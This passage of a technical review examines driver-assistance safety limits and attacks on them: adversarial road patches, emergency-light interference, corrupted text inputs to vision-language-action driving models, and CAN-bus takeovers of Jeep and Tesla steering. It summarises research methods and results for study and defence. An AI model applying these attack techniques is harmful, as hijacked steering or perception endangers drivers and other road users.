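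The UN limits have a similar effect. If a wrong command increases sideways acceleration steadily at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s², the increase takes 0.6 seconds. A car that started 0.85 metres from the lane line reaches it about 0.4 seconds later.

A much tighter limit would conflict with the purpose of the system. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 300 metres requires 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so a limiter that allows the car to follow such a bend must also allow the same steering on a straight road. UNECE Regulation 79 also requires lane-keeping systems to be able to handle at least 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h. A limit that blocked the 0.9 m/s² error would leave very little room above this minimum.

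A limit on acceleration does not cap the sideways speed that builds up. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, from the Australasian crash-test programme ANCAP, lists a high override torque and dangerous sideways speed after a correction among the signs of a poor lane-support system. A system can therefore stay within every instantaneous limit and still leave the driver with a difficult correction.

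Speed commands raise the same problem. At the openpilot limit of 2 m/s², a car gains 5 m/s, or 18 km/h, in 2.5 seconds. If it started at 30 m/s, it now has 36% more kinetic energy and is 6.25 metres closer to a vehicle ahead that kept a steady speed. Braking at 3.5 m/s² for 2.5 seconds slows the car by 31.5 km/h, and a driver behind who did not react would come almost 11 metres closer. Both commands are legitimate in some traffic, so a controller cannot identify an error from the numbers alone.

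Unlike the E-Gas monitor, which can check torque against the pedal, openpilot's steering limiter has no reference for where the lane goes. A rule about where the car ends up would need one. For emergency steering, Regulation 79 forbids crossing a lane marking or, where there is no marking, moving more than 0.75 metres sideways. A simple computer could estimate the sideways movement from motion sensors, but it could not find the lane marking with them.

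### Comma.ai's claim about the neural network

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai claims that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". It argues that users may therefore change the driving model, as long as they do not change the panda code or driver monitoring.

Functional safety concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and comma.ai defines a safe response as one that stays within the limits and stops when the driver intervenes. The panda enforces both requirements, whatever the network outputs. In 2018, comma.ai classified everything on the main openpilot device as "quality management", the ISO 26262 category for functions without special safety requirements. Under that classification, a bad path is a quality problem, not a safety failure, because the driver must always watch the road.

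A wrong path can take the car out of its lane even within the controllers' limits, and whether it then crashes depends on the driver and the surrounding traffic. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks on openpilot's perception without any safety interventions, and every run ended in an accident.

The claim also has an internal difficulty, because the limits on steering and acceleration are acceptable only if the driver is paying attention. Constant attention is the first principle of comma.ai's safety model, and openpilot supports it with a camera pointed at the driver. A neural network interprets the images on the main device, not on the panda, so the assumption of an attentive driver depends partly on that network, even though the limits themselves do not.

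Even so, the separation is valuable. If the panda works correctly and receives correct inputs, a faulty driving model cannot raise its own torque limit or stop the brake pedal from cancelling control. An attacker who can alter only the driving model therefore can't make any movement outside the limits, such as a violent jerk of the wheel that would give the driver almost no chance to respond.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

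A limiter cannot compute a better command, so it can only reduce or block one that it rejects. Comma.ai justifies this with the premise that at level 2 "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver must never rely on the car to start or continue an action.

Losing assistance in a bend can put the car out of its lane, though it is usually harmless on a straight, empty road with an attentive driver. A car travelling at 30 m/s through a bend with a radius of 500 metres must accelerate at 1.8 m/s² towards the inside. If the steering torque disappears and the wheels straighten at once, the car accelerates towards the outside at the same rate relative to the lane. If it starts 0.85 metres from the lane line, it reaches the line after about 0.97 seconds. Real wheels take some time to straighten, which gives the driver slightly longer.

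Comma.ai's 2018 requirements specified that after an immediate loss of steering torque in a turn, the driver must have at least one second before the car deviated significantly. This implies that it is not always safe for the system to do nothing.

UNECE also treats a sudden loss of assistance as a hazard. Regulation 171 requires the system to avoid a sudden loss of steering support if the car reaches the system's limits and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking without steering input from the driver. After a failure, the system must reduce assistance gradually if that is safe. When assistance ends, the driver must still be able to control the car, allowing for reaction time.

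The regulation also treats speed and steering separately. The driver's braking overrides the speed control, but the manufacturer must keep the car controllable if other assistance then ends, for example by having the car continue to steer while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Under comma.ai's 2018 rule, pressing the brake pedal ended both speed control and steering assistance. That made cancellation simple and predictable, but a driver who braked in a bend also had to take over the steering immediately.

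Comma.ai's premise that doing nothing is safe should be limited to cases where an attentive driver has enough time to take over. An attacker may not need to get excessive commands past the limiter. If those commands make the limiter block steering in a bend, the resulting loss of torque can cause harm.

According to ISO's summary of *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the lane-keeping standard that comma.ai follows, lane-keeping assistance does not prevent possible lane departures, and the driver always remains responsible for safe operation.

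### When the limiter's inputs are false

A limiter also depends on measurements. It may need the car's speed to choose a torque limit, the driver's torque to detect an override, or the brake pedal's position to cancel control. If one of these inputs is false, even correct code can apply the wrong limit.

Turning the wheels of a nearly stationary car takes a lot of torque, so many steering controllers have a mode for automatic parking that allows far more torque than lane centering may use. UNECE permits automated steering for parking only up to 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. The steering controller needs a correct speed reading to enforce such a rule.

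In the example car from the previous section, turning the steering wheel by 24 degrees at 5 mph (8 km/h) in a car park produces a sideways acceleration of 0.05 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. The acceleration grows with the square of speed, so the same angle at 67 mph (108 km/h) on a motorway would require 9 m/s². That is close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, and the car could spin or leave the road.

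On a closed airstrip, Comma.ai tested a Toyota Prius's parking mode at high speed while the steering controller received a false low speed. The engineer who described the test had expected the car to flip. Even an attentive driver may be unable to correct the steering in this mode in time, because the motor can be stronger than the driver and the controller no longer applies its usual high-speed limit.

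An additional limiter outside the steering controller would only partly solve the problem. It could use the steering-wheel angle reported on the CAN bus to restrict how fast the wheel turns, but the angle sensor was not designed for a safety-critical check and can fail or give wrong readings. The steering controller could do a better check itself by calculating the rate from how it drives its own motor. Comma.ai also notes that the panda does not meet grade D of ISO 26262, the grade that applies to electronic power steering.

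False readings of the driver's effort can also bypass the assistance limits. If a device changes the torque sensor's reading, the power-steering controller amplifies a pull that the driver never made. Early Waymo test cars steered this way. This method can be safe if it is engineered rigorously enough, but the stricter limit on assistance commands offers no protection because the controller treats the false reading as the driver's own effort.

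In each of these cases, how well a limiter protects against an attacker depends largely on whether the attacker can influence the measurements it uses. A limiter that gets the car's speed from an unauthenticated message protects much less well against an intruder than against a faulty driving model. A limiter that compares several independent measurements is harder to mislead, because they all have to be wrong in a consistent way.

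### Steering without a mechanical link

In cars that still have a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, the driver and the motor apply torque to the same mechanism. If assistance commands have a low torque limit, the driver can overpower the motor by turning the wheel harder.

Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. Sensors measure how far the driver turns the steering wheel, a computer sends a command to motors at the front axle, and another motor creates resistance at the steering wheel. UNECE classifies this as full-power steering, in which energy supplies alone provide the steering force, so pulling harder on the steering wheel adds no force at the tyres. The driver can override the system only if the sensors register the driver's movement and the software gives it priority.

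In a conventional car, the 50-newton limit caps the effort needed to overcome the assistance through a mechanical connection, but in a steer-by-wire car it caps the effort needed for the electronics to recognise an override. If the software ignored the driver's input, the wheel could be easy to turn while the car continued on the wrong path.

Steer-by-wire is still uncommon. Electrek credits Tesla's Cybertruck with bringing it to mass production and lists it as an option on the Lexus RZ 450e. In 2026, Mercedes announced a version for its updated EQS saloon, which Edmunds describes as optional. Consumer Reports confirms that the EQS version has no physical connection between the steering wheel and the front wheels. In the prototype that Autocar's *Driven* tested, the steering wheel turned only 170 degrees from one end of its range to the other, so a small hand movement can replace several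 turns of a conventional wheel.

Auto Express reports that Mercedes backs up its steer-by-wire system with a fully redundant set of electronics, while Infiniti's system, around a decade earlier, kept a physical back-up. The Infiniti driver could still steer if the electronics failed, but the car retained much of the hardware that steer-by-wire could remove.

Regulation 79 requires a full-power steering system to keep working after certain failures. If the energy source for its control signals fails, the car must still complete at least 24 figures of eight, with loops 40 metres across, at 10 km/h, which is about six kilometres of continuous steering over about 36 minutes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026), a UN working group approved an amendment in May 2026 and sent it for a vote in November 2026. The amendment would clarify that after a failure in the control transmission, the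 driver must still be able to steer as well as with an intact system.

These rules mainly address breakdowns. UNECE assumes in Regulation 79 that no more than one failure occurs in the steering equipment at a time, which is reasonable when parts fail independently. An attacker could break that assumption by changing software that both sets of electronics share. The driver could still brake, but could no longer force the front wheels back by hand.

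## Attacks through the scene and the sensors

An attacker needs access to the car's wiring or to one of its computers to forge a speed reading or an override signal, but may need only some paint to show a camera a false lane. Every message on the car's network is genuine in that case, so checking which computer sent it would not reveal the attack.

### What an adversarial patch exploits

Some attacks present a false scene. Nguyen and colleagues projected fake lane lines onto the track of small robot cars travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. The cars steered far off their normal course, while computing time and frame rate barely changed. The network was following the markings on the track, as it had been trained to do.

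An adversarial patch is a pattern that a person would dismiss as dirt or decoration but that strongly changes the network's output. Engineers train a network by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the output, and the same mathematics gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate whether to lighten or darken each pixel to move the planned path to the left, and then change all the pixels together.

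Tiny changes add up because the attacker coordinates them. Suppose each of an image's 100,000 pixels affects the output with a weight of either +0.001 or -0.001. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output raises it by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical total is only about 0.003. Real networks are more complicated, but the sum explains why ordinary dirt can be harmless when a calculated pattern is not. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) recounts a well-known example in which faint noise changed a network's answer from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3%.

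An attacker who places a patch in the scene can alter only part of the camera's view, so the changes must be larger than if the attacker could alter every pixel. The patch must also work after printing, from different distances and angles, and in different light, so researchers optimise its pattern over many simulated variations at once.

How an attacker can develop the pattern depends largely on how much they know about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate the pattern directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results, or has no access at all and develops the pattern on a different network, hoping it transfers to the target.

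### Keen Lab's road markings

Keen Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The researchers had already broken into the Autopilot computer of their own test car, which also let them take over its steering. For the lane experiments, they used this access to feed images to the network and read its output. They treated the network as a black box and searched for patterns by trial and error. Someone who put the resulting markings on a road would not need to break into the target car.

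The researchers first tried to hide a lane line. In digital images, heavy noise around the line removed it from the network's output, but lighter noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the left line made it disappear from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice them. They concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, probably because Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

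A network that can complete a broken line might also find a line where there is none. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that adding three small squares to an image made the network detect a lane with high confidence. The lab then placed small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With Autosteer on, the car followed the stickers as if they continued its own lane marking and drove into the oncoming lane. The lab documents the test with a diagram and pictures from inside the car but gives no success rate.

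In a reply included on the summary page for Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, Tesla called the test "not a real-world concern" because the driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla did not dispute there that the markings changed the car's behaviour. Its argument relies on the driver to correct the car, so it is weaker when the driver has less time to react.

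The test's location is a more serious limitation. The stickers worked at an intersection, where the car had no continuous lane lines to follow. An attack on a marked road has to overcome the real lane lines, which are still in view.

### Dirty Road

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) targeted the lane detector in openpilot v0.7.0, released in December 2019. The detector passed lane lines to a separate steering planner. The researchers chose roads with clear lane lines and assumed a white-box attacker who also had the car's dimensions and a recording of the target road. The attack pattern looked like pale stains on a repaired stretch of asphalt. It left the real lane lines visible and was always darker than they were.

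The attack was harder because the car could change its steering angle by no more than 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even a huge error in a single image could turn the steering by only 1.25 degrees before the next image arrived, which would move the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways at 72 km/h. So the pattern had to keep working in successive images while the car's movement changed the view.

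Sato and colleagues therefore included the car's movement in the calculation. They used a simple motion model to predict where the car would go, then warped the recorded images to match its new position. They ran the lane detector on the warped images, adjusted the pattern to bend the planned path further, and repeated the process.

The researchers used 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads, and tried to push the car left in one test and right in another for each recording, making 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. Leaving the lane required a drift of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of the scenarios, and two more visible versions succeeded in all of them. On average, the car left its lane in about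 0.9 seconds.

These attacks did not need extreme steering. To drift 0.735 metres in 0.9 seconds, a car needs a constant sideways acceleration of 2 × 0.735 / 0.9², or about 1.8 m/s². This estimate is rough because the average time covers both types of road, but it is well below the 3 m/s² that UN Regulation 79 permits for lane keeping and the 2.5 m/s² implied by comma.ai's current steering limit.

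The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. Sato and colleagues also compared shorter patches with two simpler methods. One optimised a pattern for a single image with random shifts in position and angle. The other painted a solid white line across the same area, in the most effective position they tried.

| Length of the area | Dirty Road pattern | Pattern for a single image | Painted white line |
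|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.3% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| 24 m | 90.8% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50.0% | 53.8% |

Accounting for the car's movement made the biggest difference when the patch was short. But a long painted line with no calculated pattern succeeded in more than half of the scenarios, so some of the weakness was in how this version of openpilot interpreted ordinary markings.

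The researchers tested whether the patch still worked when printed by building a paper road at 1:12 scale and pointing a real openpilot camera at it. Openpilot output a steering request of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had calculated. Without the patch, the request was 0.9 degrees to the right. Under 12 lighting conditions, the request with the patch stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left. The camera was stationary, so the experiment tested how openpilot responded to the printed patch but not how a car would move.

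The researchers tested the car's movement in a driving simulator, using openpilot v0.6.6 and a 70-metre patch. The car started from 18 positions, with ten runs from each, on a highway and on a local road. In every run it hit the target they had chosen, either a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck.

In *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, Sato, Shen and colleagues describe a further test with a 2019 Toyota Camry running openpilot. They drove at about 45 km/h on a little-used dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its automatic emergency braking did not activate. Openpilot's lane departure warning did not activate either, because it used the same lane detector that the attack had corrupted.

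In the Camry test, the researchers did not put a patch on the road but replaced the lane detector's output with a recording of its output during a simulated attack. The result is good evidence that a real car would follow the false lane lines, but it does not show whether a full-size patch would produce them. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the complete chain from patch to steering, because they had no private track and openpilot would not engage on the Camry at lower speeds.

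The follow-up also surveyed 100 drivers, who viewed a series of images of a patch getting closer and chose when they would take over from a lane-centering system. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% chose to take over before it began to affect the steering. The two fainter patterns prompted no more takeovers than a clean road patch 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane. Respondents had no real traffic to watch and did not have to stay attentive for long, so the survey is better evidence of how the patches look to drivers than of how drivers would behave at the wheel.

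Five standard ways of cleaning up an image, including compression and blurring, left the attack's success rate at 99% or higher at settings that preserved normal driving in every scenario. The pattern was coarse enough to survive being printed and filmed, so mild blurring left most of it intact.

Openpilot's steering no longer uses lane lines, so an attack designed to bend them would need a new objective. An attacker could try to move the planned path directly, but the Dirty Road results do not show how well that would work against a current model.

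### Emergency lights

A light source can interfere with a camera without any calculation. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied flashing emergency lights after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four publicly available object detectors on the video.

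The detectors identified the car with more than 90% confidence when the lights were off, but when they were on, confidence rose and fell with the flashing and dropped below 40% in three of the detectors. In one pair of images, it fell from 98% to 3%. The software treats an object as absent if confidence drops below a threshold set by its developers. The effect appeared mainly in the dark, and tracking objects across images did not prevent it.

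An attacker would need only a set of lights, not any knowledge of the network. The same thing can happen by accident when a driver who is not watching the road approaches a real police car.

Feldman and colleagues describe tests with seven commercial systems, but they used only the systems' cameras to record footage, which they then analysed with public detectors instead of the makers' own software. Two of the systems were level-2 cars. The other five were add-on devices that the researchers class as level 1, although the functions they list for these devices only detect vehicles or give warnings. The researchers warn that their explanation may not match the actual causes of the Tesla crashes.

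NHTSA told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in some circumstances. That is evidence of a real problem, but not necessarily of the mechanism found in the public detectors. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme.

### Traffic signs and production cars

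In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested traffic-sign attacks more directly on production cars, using four models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' neural networks, so they used three published methods to design stickers against two public detectors, then checked whether the stickers also hid stop signs or 25 mph signs from the cars.

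Of the 30 combinations of sign, method, public detector and car, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, both using the stop sign on the same car model, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks in the original studies.

Memory made it harder to hide signs from some of these cars. In three of the four models, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, and the car cleared it only after passing its location. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once.

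Suppose there are ten such moments with independent outcomes. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it throughout the approach in only 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). If the network has just a 10% chance of detecting a fake sign at each moment, it detects the sign at least once in 65% of cases. Keeping detected signs in memory therefore protects against missed signs but makes false ones more dangerous.

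Memory is only part of the explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed to show the stop sign had it. Differences between the public detectors and the makers' own networks probably matter too.

Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park and judged each attack by whether the correct sign appeared on the car's display. The tests are therefore strong evidence about sign recognition in production cars, but they did not measure changes in steering, acceleration or braking. In some cars, sign recognition only informs the driver, while in others it can also affect speed.

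### Models that output the path themselves

An end-to-end driving model outputs the path or command itself, so an attacker can target that output directly, without having to cause errors in a lane detector that feeds a separate planner.

Attacks that alter the digital image are the easiest to calculate. *UniAda* (2026) adds the same nearly invisible pattern to many images to change steering and acceleration in three end-to-end models. It caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than the closest competing method did. But an attacker would need to add the pattern after the camera has recorded the image, which requires access to the car's data.

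Printed patches can be much weaker than digital attacks. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested both against several driving models on recorded drives. On one model, GTRS-Dense, patches reduced the driving score by no more than 3.3%, while digital attacks reduced it substantially. The study attributes the patches' small effect to the difficulty of making one patch work everywhere, not to the network being robust in general. The effect of a printed pattern therefore has to be tested separately from that of a digital attack.

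In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for one pattern that works everywhere. Their system, JackZebra, shows patterns on a screen on the back of a vehicle driving about 12 metres ahead of the victim. The researchers calculate separate patterns for five steering directions. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim, and the software changes the pattern if the victim turns too much or too little.

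This feedback keeps the victim on the attacker's route, so no single pattern has to work perfectly. In the simulator, the victim's steering shifted in the intended direction after about three quarters of the pattern changes.

Sun and colleagues tested two end-to-end models, SimLingo and TCP, on 39 alternative routes with up to three intersections. Each model reached the attacker's destination on 34 of them. The success rate was lower on routes with three intersections, at 10 out of 13 for each model. Some attacks failed because the attacking vehicle lost its place at a red light or the road was too narrow, and others because the simulator crashed. In a separate test of one route under 14 weather and lighting conditions, the victim failed to complete the route in three of them because of heavy rain or reflections at a cloudy sunset.

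In the main tests, the attacker had the parameters of the victim model or a similar one. The researchers also calculated patterns on one version of TCP and used them against two others, on four routes each. One version followed all four routes to the end. The other completed two and covered 79% and 89% of the remaining two. All these versions use the same type of image encoder, so this is an easier test of transfer than an attack on a carmaker's unknown network would be.

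The researchers measured stealth by comparing the attacked drives with normal drives along the same routes. A further comparison, with the victim behind the same vehicle but with its screen blank, would separate the effect of the patterns from any tendency to follow the vehicle ahead.

The physical test took place in two indoor settings. The victim, a small model car called a Donkey Car, had instructions to drive straight and sent its camera images over Wi-Fi to a server running TCP. The attacking model car displayed patterns on a phone. In the first setting, patterns for left and right turns produced average steering angles of 20.5 degrees left and 13.1 degrees right, compared with 1.4 degrees right without a pattern. A pattern on a physical screen can therefore change the steering of a physical camera-controlled vehicle, but the test involved no route, traffic or full-size car.

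JackZebra targets driverless cars whose passengers may not know the route. In a level-2 car, the driver is more likely to notice a wrong turn, and many level-2 systems do not turn at intersections. The more relevant risk for these cars is that a vehicle ahead can keep a misleading pattern in view for as long as the car follows it, whereas a patch on the road affects the car only until the car passes it.

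### Corrupted text instead of a corrupted scene

A vision-language-action model's text input may come from a voice assistant or a navigation system. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard and colleagues left the camera images unchanged but altered the text by changing capitalization, scrambling words and adding wrong characters, while keeping its meaning.

The attack in ReasonBreak is black-box, but it requires control over the digital text the model receives. The study does not test whether someone could cause the same errors by speaking to the car or placing a sign beside the road. It is therefore weaker evidence for an attack from outside the car than the black-box label might suggest.

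In simulations based on 50 recorded road clips, the corrupted text changed the trajectory in 72.0% of closed-loop runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48.0% with Alpamayo 1.5. The attacker used a new random corruption at each step and did not search for the most effective one. The trajectory counted as changed if the car strayed farther from the recorded path than it did with clean text, by more than a set margin and for a sustained period. The attacks also led to collisions and departures from the road or lane, though a run could count without either.

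Attacks on the trajectory succeeded less often on single recorded scenes, at 33.6% and 11.5%, even though the attacker could try many corruptions of each text. The two tests define success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

Malicious instructions in clean text had little effect on the models. Spelling and formatting caused the disruption, and simple software can correct both. A filter that removed symbols, converted letters to lower case and corrected words from a small vocabulary reduced the success rate of attacks on the model's written reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. Attacks on the trajectory also succeeded less often. An attacker who knew about the filter might find text that gets past it.

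### When a missed sign does not change the drive

A high error rate in a network does not necessarily lead to dangerous driving. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published stop-sign attacks with a complete driving system. They filmed printed signs on a real road from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often four public detectors missed them. They then reproduced these error rates in a simulator, where other software tracked the sign, planned the stop and controlled the car.

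The most effective attack had an average misdetection rate of 71.2%, but the simulated car still stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The other attacks caused no violations either.

Part of the explanation is that the study's average gives equal weight to each distance range, including those where the detector cannot recognise even a clean sign. The detection rates that Wang and colleagues report imply that the same detector missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points to the average. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

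Tracking provides further protection. A tracker keeps an object through brief gaps and deletes it only after the detector has missed it in a set number of images in a row. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each image, independently of the others, its chance of hiding the sign in six given images in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For 40 images, the chance is 1.5%. The full run of misses has to occur before the car must brake, since losing the sign after that no longer matters.

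Wang and colleagues used this insight to improve the attacks. They concentrated on the distances between where the detector first recognises a sign and where the car must begin braking, and gave more weight to the image sizes that occur most often during an approach. These changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Against one detector, the improved attack caused a violation in all ten runs at 35 mph and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. At 25 mph, it succeeded in only one of ten runs, even after a further adjustment.

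The initial finding of no violations also depended on the system's settings. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s², one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. In a separate experiment, a published T-shirt pattern that hid pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned version raised this to 82%.

The objection therefore shows that crash rates cannot be inferred directly from misdetection rates, but not that complete systems are safe from these attacks. An attacker who knows how the software filters out brief errors can also aim more precisely for errors that last long enough to pass the filter.

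The objection applies less strongly to lane centering. A car needs to recognise a stop sign only a few times during an approach, and it can remember the sign between detections. Steering needs a new path many times a second, and an old estimate of the lane soon becomes useless in a bend. Dirty Road also measured the car's position instead of the detector's error rate, so its success figures include the effects of the planner and steering limits.

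### Results from cars, simulators and toy platforms

A closed-loop test is most informative when it includes the complete driving system and the physical pattern affects every image. Few of these experiments meet both conditions.

| Experiment | Platform | How the attack reached the system | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Production Tesla | Stickers on the ground | Yes |
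| Sato and colleagues, 80 scenarios | Openpilot with a motion model | Patch added to recorded images | Yes, with warped images |
| Sato and colleagues, Camry | Production car with openpilot | Recorded lane-detector output | No, the recording replaced the detector's output |
| Feldman and colleagues | Public detectors | Real lights filmed by car and add-on cameras | No |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Four production cars | Stickers on signs | No, judged by the display |
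| Wang and colleagues (2023) | Simulator | Error rates measured with printed signs | Yes, with simulated detection errors |
| Sun and colleagues, routes | Simulator | Patterns on a simulated screen | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, indoor test | Model car | Patterns on a phone | Yes |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Simulator | Corrupted digital text | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Small robot cars | Projected lane lines | Yes |

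Dirty Road and JackZebra provide the best closed-loop evidence that a visual pattern can control steering long enough to matter. Both require detailed knowledge of the target or a similar network, and neither tests a physical pattern against a full-size moving car. The improved stop-sign attacks also succeed in closed-loop tests, but those tests simulate the detection errors.

Traffic and additional sensors could still change the results for end-to-end models. *AD²* (2026) points out that earlier closed-loop work on these models measured steering without other traffic, and that another study used only recorded drives. Its tests use driving models that combine a camera with other sensors. They disrupt the camera, both continuously and at intervals, and count traffic violations in a simulator with other vehicles. This is closer to the conditions in which a car would have to recover, but it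 is not a test of a production system.

Keen Lab's experiment is the only one in the table in which physical markings changed the path of a production car through its own cameras, network and steering. It used 2018 software at an intersection without continuous lane lines. It proves that such an attack was possible, but can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed against a current car on a marked road.

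## Attacks inside the vehicle: computer, network and model

A car's steering controller takes commands from the driver and from other computers, such as a parking assistant or the driver-assistance computer, depending on the car and its speed. An attacker who takes over one of these computers, or forges its messages on the car's network, can turn the wheels without placing anything on the road. The best-known early example, a series of attacks on a Jeep, did not involve learned perception.

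### The Jeep attacks of 2015 and 2016

In 2010, university researchers shut off a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending messages on its CAN bus. Steering attacks came later. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) traces them to automatic parking and lane keeping, which need a steering controller that accepts commands over the bus. In 2012, Valasek and Miller had attacked a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a direct connection to the bus.

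In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely attacked a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment unit, which they could reach over the mobile phone network from anywhere in the United States. The unit was connected to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, and the steering controller was on one of them.

The entertainment unit's main processor could not send CAN messages. A second chip inside the unit sent them, acting as a gateway. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, recalls that the pair were able to reprogram this chip because it did not verify new code before accepting it. Miller doubts that they would have continued beyond the entertainment unit if the chip had verified the code.

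They could now send any message, but the real parking assistant was still sending the steering controller messages that no parking manoeuvre was under way. In the Prius, the brake controller had acted on whichever of two conflicting messages arrived more often, but the Jeep's parking assistance switched off when messages conflicted.

Valasek and Miller therefore silenced the real parking assistant with a diagnostic function meant for mechanics, then sent steering commands in its place. Most of a car's computers ignore diagnostic requests above about 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h), so this worked only at low speed.

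A year later, the pair steered the same Jeep at high speed. Naked Security's *How to hack a Jeep Cherokee* explains that they found another way to silence the parking assistant and then sent the steering controller false speed readings. The controller registered a speed below 7 mph, so it accepted parking commands on the motorway. The airstrip test by comma.ai exposed the same weakness in a Prius. The pair also made the Jeep accelerate by imitating its adaptive cruise control, although the driver could correct the speed with the buttons.

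The 2016 attack required a connection to the car's diagnostic port. In SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep’s Steering, Brakes, Acceleration*, Fiat Chrysler says the attack took expert knowledge, a long time to write the code and "prolonged physical access". That is a fair limit on the demonstration, but the steering controller could not distinguish messages sent through the diagnostic port from those sent by a hacked entertainment unit, so a remote attacker who could send arbitrary messages might have achieved the same result.

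In a related attack, researchers at the security company PCAutomotive remotely accessed a 2020 Nissan Leaf and turned its steering wheel while the car was moving (Electrek, 2025). According to CyberInsider, the gateway between the car's networks filtered messages poorly, and the researchers sent the steering request to the driver-assistance computer as a diagnostic command. Because that computer could already control the steering, they did not need to falsify an image or alter a neural network.

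### Keen Lab's takeover of a Tesla's Autopilot computer

Keen Lab's researchers gained access to a Tesla's Autopilot computer, which helped them develop their road stickers and also let them steer the car. *Over-the-Air*, by Nie, Liu and colleagues, describes how they reached that computer in cars running 2017 software. They broke into the central display through its web browser, gained full control of the display's operating system, then exploited a flaw in the program that updates the Autopilot computer.

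The Autopilot computer had few connections to the outside world, which made it hard to attack directly. But it accepted update instructions from the display, so a weakness in the display's web browser could eventually give an attacker control of the steering.

The steering experiment used the same Model S as the sticker tests. Full control of the Autopilot computer was not enough at first, because its steering commands passed through a separate chip that acted as a gateway to the steering controller's bus. Tencent Keen Security Lab lists several barriers:

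- The gateway chip separated the Autopilot computer from the buses for steering and propulsion.
- Each steering message carried a timestamp and a counter that rose by one every time.
- A second, private CAN bus provided redundancy.
- A field in the message had to indicate that steering control was active.

The forged steering messages that the researchers sent to the gateway chip failed because of these protections. The counter makes forgery difficult. If the genuine program sends messages numbered 17, 18 and 19 and an attacker inserts another number 18, the receiver can reject the duplicate.

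The researchers then stopped competing with the genuine program and modified it while it was running. It still produced its normal messages with the correct timestamp and counter, but the researchers replaced the steering angle before each message left the computer. The receiver therefore got a single, consistent stream from the expected sender. The barriers could detect a message from the wrong source or in the wrong order, but not a change to the source itself.

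To demonstrate their control, the researchers steered the car with a wireless gamepad. A phone passed the gamepad's movements to the car over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. How much they could do depended on what the car was doing:

| State of the car | Steering control that Keen Lab reports |
|---|---|
| Parked | No limitations |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | Possible at around 8 km/h |
| Adaptive cruise control on, high speed | No limitations |
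| Adaptive cruise control off | Possible, but with few details |

In the second case, the car seems to have treated the gear change as part of automatic parking. In the third, it was in a state where the steering controller normally expects commands from Autopilot. In each state, the researchers had largely the same control that Tesla gave its own software.

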